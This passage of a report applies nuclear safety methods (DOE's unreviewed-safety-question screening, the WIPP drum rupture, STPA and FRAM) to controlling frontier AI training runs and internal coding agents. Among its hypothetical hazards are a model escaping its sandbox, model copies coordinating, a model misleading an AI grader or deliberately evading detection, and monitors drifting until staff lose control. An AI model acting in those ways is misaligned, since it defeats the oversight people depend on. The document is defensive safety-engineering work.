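The scope statement describes what the team intends to do. Those plans must fall inside the operating envelope set by the hazard analysis, and the envelope is usually wider than the plans. In the specimen, the team plans to halt at 40%, and the analysis extends to 50%.

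Nuclear facilities use several kinds of limit to define their envelopes, as the Department of Energy's *Appendix A to Subpart B to Part 830* explains. Imagine a vessel of radioactive liquid, again with invented numbers:

- **Safety limit:** the pressure must never exceed 10 bar, because above that the vessel might burst.
- **Limiting control setting:** a relief valve opens automatically at 8 bar, before the pressure can reach the safety limit.
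- **Limiting condition for operation:** at least two pressure gauges must work. If one fails, staff have a set time to repair it before they must take further action, such as shutting down.
- **Surveillance requirement:** staff test the gauges every month. If a gauge fails its test, they treat it as broken until they can show that it works.

If the pressure passes 10 bar, staff must bring the plant to a safe and stable condition, and the contractor needs DOE's authorisation to restart. In the rough equivalent for the specimen run, the 50% hacking score is the safety limit, the halt at 40% is the control setting, and a working log of network connections is a condition for operation.

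The comparison is imperfect, because using a steel vessel does not make it stronger or more capable, whereas a training run is meant to change the model. The run can therefore leave its envelope even when everyone follows the plan and no setting changes. A developer needs limits on what the model may become as well as on what staff may do to it.

### The unreviewed safety question process

DOE's nuclear contractors often want to change a pump, a procedure or an experiment after DOE has approved their safety analysis. The **unreviewed safety question** (USQ) process, set out in Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, section 830.203, determines which changes need DOE's approval. This screening keeps DOE's reviewers from spending most of their time on trivial changes, without leaving every decision to contractors, who could gradually undermine the analysis DOE approved.

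The rule applies to facilities with enough radioactive material to have significant consequences in an accident. As FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process* sets out, a contractor must use a DOE-approved screening procedure in four situations:

1. It makes a temporary or permanent change to the facility that the safety analysis describes.
2. It makes a temporary or permanent change to the procedures that the analysis describes.
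3. It wants to run a test or experiment that the analysis does not describe.
4. It has reason to think that the analysis itself may be inadequate, for example because it may not be "bounding", meaning that it may not cover the worst conditions it should.

Screening then consists of the seven questions below, which break down the three-part definition of a USQ in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020). For each question, the right-hand column gives an invented event in the specimen training run that would lead to a "yes".

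| Question | Event in the training run |
|---|---|
| Could an accident that the analysis covers become more likely? | Engineers connect the sandbox directly to a public package repository, which gives the model a new way out. |
| Could the consequences of that accident become worse? | They move the sandbox to machines that also hold customers' data. |
| Could an equipment malfunction that the analysis covers become more likely? | They triple the number of simultaneous attempts, which may overload the connection log. |
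| Could the consequences of that malfunction become worse? | They remove the backup log, so a failure of the main one leaves them blind. |
| Could a different type of accident become possible? | They let separate attempts exchange messages, so copies of the model could coordinate. |
| Could a different type of malfunction become possible? | They replace the grading programs with another AI model, which the model in training might learn to mislead. |
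| Might the analysis fail to cover the worst case, or be inadequate in some other way? | The hacking score rises by five points a day when the analysis assumed two. |

A single "yes" makes the change a USQ, and the contractor must get DOE's approval before making it. DOE may study the change and approve it without conditions, so a USQ is not necessarily dangerous. If every answer is "no", the contractor can proceed without approval, though it must send DOE a summary of its determinations each year. The definition covers what "could" happen, so a contractor cannot answer "no" merely because the harm seems unlikely.

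When a contractor discovers that its analysis may be wrong, the rule requires it to put or keep the facility in a safe condition and notify DOE. The contractor must then screen the problem, promptly report the result, and evaluate how safe the situation is. It must send DOE that evaluation before lifting any restrictions it imposed. An AI developer could follow the same order: if a model gets through a sandbox by an unforeseen route, the team would halt the run before working out whether the route matters.

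In 2020, the Department of Energy (DOE) removed the test for any reduction in a "margin of safety" from the definition of a USQ. The department found the term vague. In its experience, the test had never identified a USQ that the other criteria would have missed, and it took attention away from more useful work. Critics pointed out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, had added other criteria when it made a similar change. DOE replied that the commission's process for facilities other than reactors does not contain them. An AI developer that requires review of any "material" change might have the same problem, because staff could argue at length about what the word means.

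In the 2020 rule, DOE also stopped separately approving each yearly update to a safety analysis, reasoning that it should approve significant changes when a contractor proposes them. Commenters worried that this would make it harder to assess cumulative changes. DOE accepted that the screening process had become more important and promised to consider further guidance on cumulative changes. The concern applies strongly to AI training, where a team may alter a run every day. Ten changes that each raise the chance of an accident by 10% together multiply it by about 2.6 (1.1 to the tenth power). The team should therefore compare each proposed change with the last state that reviewers fully analysed, not with yesterday's settings.

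The rule forbids contractors to use the graded approach for USQ screening. The ban makes sense because screening tests whether the earlier judgement of the hazard still holds. A contractor that screened less carefully because it thought a job was safe would be relying on the judgement it was supposed to test.

Full screening of every setting might still greatly slow a research team. EFCOG, an association of DOE contractors, describes a version in which experts screen more efficiently, and DOE found that this version complied with the rule and could produce equivalent results. A developer could save more time by having software compare each run's settings with its scope statement. Changes within the stated limits would go ahead automatically, and a person would answer the seven questions for the rest. The software would need to detect changes in code, data and permissions as well as in the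 main settings file, or engineers could bypass it by accident.

### The drum at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant is DOE's underground repository in New Mexico for waste from nuclear weapons work. On 14 February 2014, a drum of waste ruptured there and released radioactive material. The Associated Press (2014) reported that the release contaminated 21 workers and shut the plant. The US Environmental Protection Agency found no public health concern. The repository did not resume burying waste until January 2017.

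In its first report, in April 2014, DOE's Accident Investigation Board blamed poor management, ineffective maintenance, weak oversight and an eroding safety culture, according to an Associated Press summary. In its second, in April 2015, the Board traced the rupture to a change in how staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed the drum.

The drum contained nitrate salts, which supply oxygen to a fire. Workers had to add an absorbent for the liquid, and the safe choice was an inorganic material that does not burn, such as clay-based cat litter. But the laboratory's written procedure called for an *organic* absorbent, and workers used a cat litter made from wheat, which is a fuel. The mixture of fuel and oxidiser slowly heated itself until the drum burst, about ten weeks after workers packed it.

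Both products were cat litter and soaked up liquid, so a reviewer who thought of the material only as "absorbent" could easily have seen no change. The USQ questions would have made the reviewer consider its effects, including whether the new absorbent could create a type of accident that the analysis did not cover. A chemist would have said yes, because it could make the waste ignite.

Having such questions available is not enough. The federal nuclear rule was already in force when Los Alamos changed its procedure. The Board faulted the laboratory for failing to understand and carry out the controls that applied to the waste, and federal officials for failing to ensure that the laboratory's packing procedures had suitable hazard controls and a rigorous review. Los Alamos packed the drum, but the accident happened at the repository, a separate organisation. The repository's staff had changed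 nothing that day that could have prompted a review of their own work.

The case suggests two rules for scope statements. First, the statement should specify the property that makes an item safe as well as the item's function. "A package source" would cover both the internal copy of 900 approved packages and the whole public repository, just as "absorbent" covered both clay and wheat. Second, an entry for the model should identify the exact checkpoint, because safeguards that worked on one checkpoint may fail on a replacement that does the same job.

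The statement should also record the reason for each limit. DOE's nuclear facilities can do this in a "bases appendix", mainly so that anyone who later changes a limit knows what it was for. A note reading "inorganic, because organic material can ignite with nitrates" might have stopped the person who edited the packing procedure. In the specimen run, a similar note would record that messages between attempts are banned to prevent copies of the model from coordinating.

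### What makes AI developers reassess

The early frontier safety frameworks called for new evaluations mainly when **effective compute** (the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase, including during training, and every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

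Anthropic kept its fourfold trigger in October 2024 but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. The companies have since replaced these rules with frameworks that rely more on judgements about capability and risk.

| Trigger | Developer and document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold effective compute, and every three months | Anthropic, 2023 policy | Superseded |
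| More than twofold effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | OpenAI, 2023 draft framework | Superseded |
| Sixfold effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Google DeepMind, 2024 framework | Superseded |
| Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Anthropic, October 2024 policy | Superseded |
| An unexpectedly large gain in capability from a minor update or a distilled model | OpenAI, 2025 Preparedness Framework | Latest published edition; OpenAI is rewriting it |
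| A significant change in access or features that makes existing reports unreliable | OpenAI, 2025 Preparedness Framework | Latest published edition; OpenAI is rewriting it |
| Further training, new uses, new connections to company systems or a serious incident, if the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Current |
| A material change in capability | Google DeepMind, 2026 framework | Current |
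| An internal model with significantly greater risks; otherwise a report every three to six months | Anthropic, 2026 policy | Current |

A distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model it distils or fine-tunes from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe capability has risen significantly. The framework's examples of a significant change in access include letting customers fine-tune a model and releasing its weights. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI may run lighter tests to decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. It may do this after releasing an updated model, or when it has reason to think a model's risks have changed.

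The great advantage of compute as a trigger for evaluations was that engineers could count it. They could forecast when the next evaluation would be due, and an auditor could check whether it had happened. But compute became a poor proxy for danger. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before. Giving a model a browser requires no training, yet it may greatly increase the harm the model can do.

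The newer triggers are closer to what matters, but some are circular. A company can discover an "unexpectedly significant" gain only by testing the update, so the gain cannot prompt the test. A rule that depends on a "material change in capability" has the same problem. The USQ process avoids it by starting with events that anyone can observe, such as a new procedure or an untried experiment, and requiring a judgement only after that. A developer could do the same by running a short test suite on every updated model and screening every new tool or permission whether or not anybody expects it to matter.

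### How often the triggers fire

If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and a company reassesses each time compute has grown by a factor of *m*, the number of reassessments a year is log *g* ÷ log *m*. If compute grows fivefold a year and the company reassesses at each doubling, that is log 5 ÷ log 2, or about 2.3 a year (one about every five months).

Fivefold growth is the upper end of the estimate in Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024). That evidence is old, and it concerns raw compute, while the companies' triggers also counted improvements in algorithms. If better algorithms made each unit of computing power three times as effective every year, fivefold growth in raw compute would become fifteenfold growth in effective compute. The table gives the number of reassessments per year at each rate.

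| Trigger | Fourfold annual growth | Fivefold annual growth | Fifteenfold annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Every fourfold increase | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Every sixfold increase | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

These are averages, and real reassessments would bunch together. Suppose a company trains a new model for 90 days at a steady rate, using five times the compute of its predecessor, and algorithms do not improve. A doubling trigger would fire on day 36, when the run has used twice the old total, and on day 72, when it has used four times the old total. It would not fire again before training ends, because the next doubling is at eight times. The finished model would go unassessed unless a separate rule required a test at the end of training.

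Fixed intervals have the opposite weakness, because the amount of progress between assessments depends on how fast the field is moving. One common measure of progress is the **task horizon**, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. With a four-month doubling time, they grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in six months. If a model could handle ten-hour tasks at one assessment, its successor might handle 28-hour tasks by the next.

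METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but closer to every four months among the most recent models it studied. At the slower rate, horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in a six-month gap between assessments. If the doubling time fell to three months, they would grow by a factor of four. A company that keeps the same interval may therefore be accepting more change between assessments each year.

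A developer could instead decide how much change it will accept between assessments and use that limit to set the interval. If task horizons double every four months, it would have to reassess about every ten weeks to keep their growth between assessments below 1.5 times. It should recalculate the interval whenever the measured doubling time changes, and treat the result as a maximum. A new tool, a surprising test score or an incident would still require an immediate review, however recent the last assessment.

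## Analysing the hazards

Once the developer has written a scope statement describing what a training run will do, the next step of the cycle is to work out how the run could lead to a loss. The developer can then choose controls for the hazards it actually has. Frontier developers already put great effort into studying the dangers of their models, but they mostly measure what a model can do. A hazard analysis also has to cover the people, software and rules around the model.

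### What developers do now

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It found mentions of expert workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but none of the frameworks described a systematic method for identifying hazards.

These discussions usually produce a **threat model**, an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help them. The term can confuse people from other fields. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that a threat model in cybersecurity describes threats *to* a system, whereas AI developers often mean threats *from* one. A company that trains a model to write software needs both kinds, because an intruder could get in through the same open network connection that the model could use to get out.

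Workshops are quick and bring in specialists from outside the company, but nobody can tell afterwards what the group overlooked. Published lists of AI risks can prompt the discussion, though Koessler and Schuett (2023) caution in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* that such lists may look more complete than they are. Databases of past incidents rely on voluntary reports and may over-represent events that attracted public attention.

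Staff then run evaluations to find out whether a model has the abilities that the threat model describes.

### Why an evaluation is not a hazard analysis

Analysts have to examine the training set-up to find a hazard such as an internet connection left open in a sandbox, because even a good test of the model's abilities will not reveal it. Two teams could start training from the same checkpoint, with the same score on the company's hacking test, when only one of them has left the connection open. The score does help analysts judge how much harm the open connection could lead to.

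Most evaluations test a model in isolation, so they reveal little about what happens when many copies work together or when a tired engineer has to judge the model's output.

A system can cause a loss even when every part of it works as designed. The most likely explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is that its legs jolted its touchdown sensors as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. In that case, the sensors responded to a real movement and the software followed its instructions, but the designers had failed to consider how the two would interact.

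Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, concluded that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to AI and argues that analysts should look for hazards in the whole system, including how people use the model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) similarly argues that an AI model may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a hazard.

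### Methods that look for failures

Older industries have well-tested methods for finding hazards, and most start from something going wrong. The table applies five of these methods to the example training run, in which a model repairs faulty programs inside a sandbox.

| Method | How it works | Example from the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Start with an unwanted event and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it | The model reaches the internet because the network filter fails *and* the alarm fails |
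| Event tree | Start with one event and branch forwards according to whether each safeguard works | The filter fails. Does the alarm sound? If so, does anyone respond? |
| Bow-tie | Put one event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and mark the barriers on each path | "Model contacts an outside server" in the middle, with the filter on the left and the emergency halt on the right |
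| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | Apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process | "No" entries in the network log: is the network quiet, or has the log stopped? |
| FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) | List each component, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure | The log fails silently, so staff believe the run is making no connections |

These methods are familiar, teachable and easy to audit. Fault trees can also combine probabilities. If a filter fails in one run out of 100 and an alarm in one out of 50, both fail in one run out of 5,000 (1/100 × 1/50), provided the failures are independent. But if both take their settings from one file, one typing error could disable both. The chance of both failing might then be closer to one in 100, and an analyst who treated them as separate components would not notice.

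*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) considers all five methods for studying how a developer might lose control of its internal AI systems, and sets them aside. It objects that fault trees, event trees and bow-ties trace harm to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. HAZOP assumes a process with well-defined stages and a clear design intent. FMEA examines components one at a time, so it is less suited to risks that come from their interactions.

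Those are good reasons not to rely on these methods for a whole company, but a training run still contains filters, logs and alarms that fail in ordinary ways. An FMEA of those parts might take an afternoon and would probably be useful enough to justify the time. Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They similarly thought the techniques would "certainly not be sufficient" for catastrophic AI risks, but that developers should still take the simple step of learning from them.

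### Putting numbers on the risk

In **quantitative risk modelling**, analysts divide a route to harm into steps, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. Campos and colleagues' proposed calculation for setting safeguards depends on such estimates. Researchers have made the most progress with cyberattacks, because they have decades of data and a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes one approach, whose developers have applied it to nine cyber risk models. They choose representative scenarios, break each into a sequence of events, estimate how often attacks succeed without AI, and use test scores to estimate how much AI changes those figures.

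Carlucci and colleagues argue that the approach does not work for loss of control. There is no accepted way to divide that risk into measurable steps, and tests of whether a model is inclined to misbehave are too immature to supply the inputs. No catastrophic case has ever occurred from which to calculate a rate.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. If each training run carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, a company would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without one (0.99 to the power of 300). Lesser incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, provide some data, but they are too few and too varied to estimate precisely how likely worse ones are.

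Numerical estimates are most useful for misuse of a released model, because there are attackers to count. For an accident during training, the developer first needs a method for finding how one could happen.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for analysing hazards, based on Nancy Leveson's theory that accidents result from inadequate control. Leveson and John Thomas describe it in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts list the commands that people and machines give one another and ask when giving or not giving each command would be dangerous, rather than asking which part might break. Engineers have used STPA in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry.

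The command "stop this training run" is a good example to analyse because many other safeguards depend on it. The following invented example continues the specimen run, which must halt if the model's hacking score reaches 40% or the network log stops working.

#### 1. Losses and hazards

The analysts first agree on the outcomes they want to prevent:

- **L1:** The model breaks into another organisation's systems.
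- **L2:** Somebody outside the company obtains the model's weights.
- **L3:** The company loses the records it would need to explain what happened.

The analysts then draw a boundary around the parts of the system that the company can control. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) illustrates this with a firm repairing a roof, which can put fences on that roof but not on the house next door. Similarly, an AI company controls its sandbox but not the security of every server on the internet.

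A hazard in STPA is a state of the system inside this boundary that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are at their worst. For the training run, the analysts might list four:

- **H1:** The model can reach systems outside its sandbox (could lead to L1 and L2).
- **H2:** The model continues training with more hacking ability than the analysis covers (L1 and L2).
- **H3:** Staff cannot see what the model is doing (L1, L2 and L3).
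- **H4:** The run's records are damaged or missing (L3).

Analysts assume the worst outside conditions so that they do not dismiss a hazard by counting on luck. If the model can reach the internet, for example, they assume that some server there is vulnerable.

#### 2. The control structure

Next, the analysts map who controls what. Each controller gives commands and receives feedback.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
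|---|---|---|
| Run owner | Approve changes; allow a stopped run to restart | Test scores, incident reports |
| Security engineer on call | Stop the run and keep it on hold | Alerts from the network log, messages from staff |
| Scheduling software | Start and end jobs on the company's chips | Status of each job |
| Model in training | Run commands in the sandbox | Results of those commands |

The table includes the model because it acts on the sandbox, even though the scheduling software and the engineer control the model.

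Dobbe lists four things that a controller needs: a goal, the ability to act, the ability to observe, and a working idea of the process it controls, which STPA calls a **process model**. The on-call engineer's goal is to halt the run when it leaves its limits. To do that, she needs permission to give the command, an alert that reaches her, and an accurate idea of what the alert means. Drawing up the table can expose a problem, such as an engineer who is responsible for stopping the run but whose account lacks permission.

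This part of the analysis includes evaluation results because they shape what staff believe about the model. If the model scores 35% on the hacking test but its real ability is well above the limit, the engineer will let the run continue because she believes the model is below the limit.

#### 3. Unsafe control actions

A command can be unsafe in four ways. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* gives the example of a chemical reactor that becomes dangerous if it contains catalyst while no cooling water is flowing. An operator could fail to open the water valve, open it when that would do harm, open it too late, or stop turning it before it is fully open. A command to stop the training run can be unsafe in the same four ways.

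| Way of being unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The network log stops working, and the engineer lets the run continue. | H3 |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The engineer selects the wrong job and shuts down a log that several other runs depend on. | H3 |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engineer stops the run only after the model has contacted an outside server. | H1 |
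| | She clears the sandboxes before saving their records. | H4 |
| Ended too soon or kept up too long | The scheduling software treats the stop as a crash and restarts the run before anyone has closed the open connection. | H1 |
| | The run stays on hold for so long that an automatic clean-up deletes its records. | H4 |

Rismani and colleagues say that a complete entry has five parts: the controller, the command, how the command is unsafe, the circumstances and the hazard. "Failure to stop the run" is too vague, because in most circumstances the run should continue. "The on-call engineer does not stop the run when the network log has failed, so staff cannot see what the model is doing" is specific enough to use.

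Carlucci and colleagues analysed a similar command, which ends one instance of an AI coding agent, and left the duration category blank. That is reasonable if ending an instance is a single act. But a training run stays stopped only until somebody or something restarts it, so analysts need to consider how long the command to stop it remains in effect.

#### 4. Loss scenarios

The analysts now ask why each unsafe action might happen. Thomas's more formal version of this step, which Carlucci and colleagues used, sorts the explanations into four classes. Here is one of each for a stop that comes too late:

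- **The controller has good information but makes the wrong decision.** The engineer sees the alert at once, but company rules require the run owner's approval and he is on a plane.
- **The information is wrong, late or missing.** The alert waits in a queue behind hundreds of routine messages.
- **The command does not get through.** The engineer gives the order, but the scheduling software is down for maintenance.
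- **The command gets through but does not have the expected effect.** The training job ends, while the sandboxes finish the commands that they had already started.

In the first case, no component fails. The engineer, the alert and the approval rule all do what the company intended, but the run still continues for hours. An FMEA that examined each of them separately could easily miss this problem.

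Dobbe's account of a fatal crash in Florida in 2016 shows why analysts should not stop at human error. A Tesla was driving on Autopilot, and neither the car nor the driver braked for a lorry crossing the road. US investigators found that the design had let the driver disengage from driving for long periods, and that the car could not recognise the crossing lorry. Likewise, if analysts find that an engineer ignored an alert, they should ask how many false alerts she had received that week.

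#### 5. Constraints

Finally, the analysts turn what they have found into **constraints**, which are conditions that the system must satisfy. *RL-STPA* (2026), a proposal to adapt the method to reinforcement learning, counts this as a fifth step, while other descriptions use four and derive the constraints along the way. The scenarios above might lead to these:

- The on-call engineer can stop the run without anyone's approval.
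- If nobody responds to an alert about the network log, the run stops by itself.
- The stop command works even when the scheduling software does not.
- A stop is complete only when every sandbox has ended and its records are safe.
- A stopped run restarts only on the run owner's order, after staff have found the cause.

Each constraint also needs a time limit, which depends on how quickly the model could do harm.

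Carlucci and colleagues write up to three constraints for each hazard: one to prevent it, one to return the system to a safe state, and one to recover if a loss has already occurred. For H2, the company must not train the model beyond the analysed range of hacking ability. If it does, it must halt the run and restrict access to the new checkpoints. If the model has already harmed somebody, the company must trace and repair the damage, and repeat the analysis before restarting.

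The main benefit of this labelling is that anyone can trace a constraint back to the loss it prevents. If an engineer later proposes letting stopped runs restart automatically, a reviewer can see that this would remove the protection against H1.

### What STPA costs, and what AI changes

The work grows quickly, even from a few commands. Carlucci and colleagues' analysis started with seven and yielded 22 unsafe control actions. A language model then generated about 250 loss scenarios, far too many to be useful, and another instance of the model grouped them into 35 general types. A developer applying the graded approach could analyse two or three commands for a modest experiment, beginning with "stop the run" and "grant network access", and reserve the full analysis for its largest runs.

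Mylius cites a pilot at Google in response to the complaint that STPA is too slow for a competitive industry. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a Google service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Thomas co-wrote the published account, and the pilot covered an existing service with known faults, not an experimental model.

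Researchers disagree about how much STPA has to change for AI. Rismani and colleagues tried it on three systems: a program that warns doctors of infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump that learns each patient's needs, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The main concepts worked for all three, but the analysts had to adapt them where a model was hard to interpret, acted on its own or produced complex output. They also found less agreement about what counts as harm than engineers usually have about an aeroplane crash. Carlucci and colleagues, by contrast, report applying STPA unchanged to an AI coding agent.

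Training poses a difficulty of its own because the model is one of the controllers and changes every day. An engineer's idea of what the model can do may become wrong within days, so the analysis must specify how she will find out when this happens.

### Mylius's trial on paper

Mylius tested STPA on Korbak and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. The agent has access to confidential code, and the company does not know whether it can trust the agent. The loss to be prevented is the theft of that code. Mylius mapped the people, monitoring models and software around the agent, listed unsafe control actions, and examined four of them in detail.

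He found technical, human and organisational causes. One technical cause was a software fault that nobody would notice because the system never checked whether a safeguard had worked. In an organisational example, which no evaluation of the agent would have revealed, staff detect a problem but delay the shutdown because of pressure to finish important research, and the security team lacks the authority to insist.

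Mylius presents STPA as a complement to evaluations. Evaluation results inform what the controllers believe, and the analysis shows which abilities the company needs to test. If a safeguard works only as long as the model lacks a certain ability, staff need a test for that ability.

His trial shows that the method can produce plausible causes, but not that it finds more than a good workshop would. The safety case he started from was a sketch, not meant to be exhaustive, and he acknowledges that other systematic methods might have reached similar results. He recommends a fairer test, in which one or two people at a company apply STPA to a single threat model, compare the results with the hazards the company has already identified, and record how long the work takes.

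### A generic developer rebuilt from public documents

In a broader 2026 study, Carlucci and colleagues examined how a company's staff could lose the ability to reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the changes that AI agents make to its software and systems in time to prevent serious harm. They had no access to a real company, so they constructed a generic one from safety frameworks, risk reports, descriptions of AI models and the laws that apply to developers.

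They gave this imaginary developer substantial protections: secure storage for model weights, automatic monitoring of its coding agents, human review of the code they write, sandboxes for at least some of them, and a way for staff to report concerns. They then looked for risks that would remain, using three methods:

- **System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA)** examines a description of how a system is supposed to operate, and checks whether each command has someone to give it and feedback to guide it.
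- **STPA** examines how those commands could become unsafe.
- **The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)** examines everyday work, in which nothing fails outright, and looks for ordinary variations that could combine into a serious problem.

#### Commands without owners

The STECA analysis identified 15 controllers, five of which were AI models that monitor or review other models, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents described monitoring and enforcement fairly fully, and most of the questions there were about whether the safeguards were fast enough, covered enough or had enough staff. The documents gave much less detail on who sets the rules and who coordinates the people applying them.

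Four tasks had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the AI may access
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use
- pausing or restricting a model in which the company has lost confidence
- reporting safety incidents to the authorities

California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess those risks and report those incidents, so an outsider might expect to learn who is responsible.

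The documents also did not identify who is responsible for writing the policies that four of the safeguards they described enforce: access controls, lists of permitted commands, automatic tests of security-relevant code, and sandboxes. A sandbox can block every forbidden connection and still offer little protection if staff have added fifty exceptions to the list of allowed connections. Reviewers who check each change separately may never look at the whole list.

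The researchers also found an imbalance in the authority over deployment. A senior safety officer can expand the use of a model by allowing temporary internal deployment before a full audit is complete, but the researchers found no named counterpart with the authority to reduce it. However, their table lists the same officer as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling, so the gap is probably narrower than their summary suggests. No one is assigned the power to pull back a model already in use when confidence in it falls, which is when a company would most need to know who is responsible.

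These gaps are in the public record. A real company may have assigned all these tasks in internal documents, and some companies publish more than others. A developer can still use the findings as a checklist, since its managers can quickly find out whether someone is responsible for each task.

#### Four patterns of gradual degradation

For the FRAM analysis, Carlucci and colleagues modelled how a developer's staff use a coding agent. An engineer assigns a task, the agent writes the code, reviewers accept or reject it, and a monitoring team checks the agent's activity, often after the work is finished. Two background activities provide computing equipment and set policies. The researchers found four ways this arrangement could degrade without any single safeguard failing.

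**Correlated control drift** occurs when the same pressures weaken several safeguards together. For example, over several months, staff might grant more exceptions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while reviewers face a growing amount of code. Each step seems sensible by itself. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous changes, so that one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check starts missing 20%, it still catches most dangerous changes, but eight in 1,000 now get past all three. That figure would be higher if the checks tended to miss the same changes.

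A model swap discontinuity occurs when a company replaces its model with a more capable one overnight, leaving its monitoring and review rules out of date because they still reflect the old model's behaviour.

Codebase saturation can occur when the agent writes code, tests and documentation that become part of the company's software, and the agent and its reviewers later use them to judge what is normal. If the agent consistently makes a certain kind of mistake, they may gradually come to accept it as normal when checking the agent's work.

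**Rationale-anchored review** can occur when an agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to confirm it instead of examining the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones, so giving reviewers more time would not solve it.

These patterns are plausible, and similar ones occur in other workplaces, but the researchers had no evidence of them at any AI company. FRAM is meant for analysts who observe how people really work, and the researchers had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. To confirm a pattern such as drift, a company would need records over time, including the number and age of its exceptions and the amount of code each reviewer handles.

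FRAM also assumes that people and machines perform as well as imperfect conditions allow, and that nobody is working against the controls. A model that deliberately tried to avoid detection would violate that assumption. The four patterns can occur even with a well-behaved model, but a company cannot use them to rule out sabotage. For that it needs threat models and tests in which a model or a person tries to defeat the safeguards.

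The study has other limits. All three methods depend on judgement, so different analysts could draw the system differently and find different hazards. The researchers used language models to help analyse documents and to suggest scenarios and patterns, which may have influenced what they considered. They also defined losses from the company's point of view, so the analysis covers harm to the public mainly through its effects on the developer. A company using STPA should include harm to outsiders in its list of losses from the start, as the training example does with L1.

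Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their hazards, because they had no data on how often each might occur or how much damage it would do. A developer has to rank them itself, using its incident history and monitoring records, but it can fix some problems before the ranking is done. Making someone responsible for pausing a model takes almost no effort, whereas reducing the amount of code each reviewer handles may require hiring people or slowing the agents down.

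## Choosing the controls

A hazard analysis produces constraints, such as "the model must not reach systems outside its sandbox", but the developer still has to choose how to meet them. To keep the model off the internet, a developer could remove the connection, filter it, monitor it, or ask engineers to use it carefully. These options give very different levels of protection.

### The hierarchy of controls

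Safety engineers rank hazard controls on five rungs, starting with the one they prefer:

1. **Remove** the hazard.
2. **Substitute** something less dangerous.
3. **Engineer** a barrier or an automatic cut-out.
4. **Administer** the work through procedures, training, permits and supervision.
5. **Protect** whoever would suffer the harm, for example with goggles.

The chemist heating toluene followed this order when she asked about a safer solvent before planning for a fume hood. If the reaction works in water, there is no flammable vapour, even if she forgets a precaution. The hood protects her only while its fan runs, the rule about staying in the room works only while she obeys it, and goggles help only once something has splashed.

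Controls higher in the hierarchy need fewer things to go right when danger arises. They also cover accidents that nobody foresaw. Removing a network connection closes every route across it, known or unknown, whereas a monitor mostly catches the behaviour its designers thought to look for. This is probably the best reason for an AI developer to start with the highest controls, since its hazards are poorly understood.

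Removing a hazard often removes a benefit too, so most hazardous jobs use controls from several levels of the hierarchy of controls. An AI developer may also have to decide early whether to remove a hazard, because it can choose its data before pretraining but has few dependable ways to take knowledge out of a finished model.

### Where AI safeguards belong

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, groups safeguards by whether they limit what a model can do, shape its behaviour, detect problems, restrict access, or help outsiders defend themselves. It does not rank them, so the rankings below are judgements, and several are debatable.

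| Measure | Rung | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not training a capability | Remove | Nobody can misuse an ability that the model lacks. |
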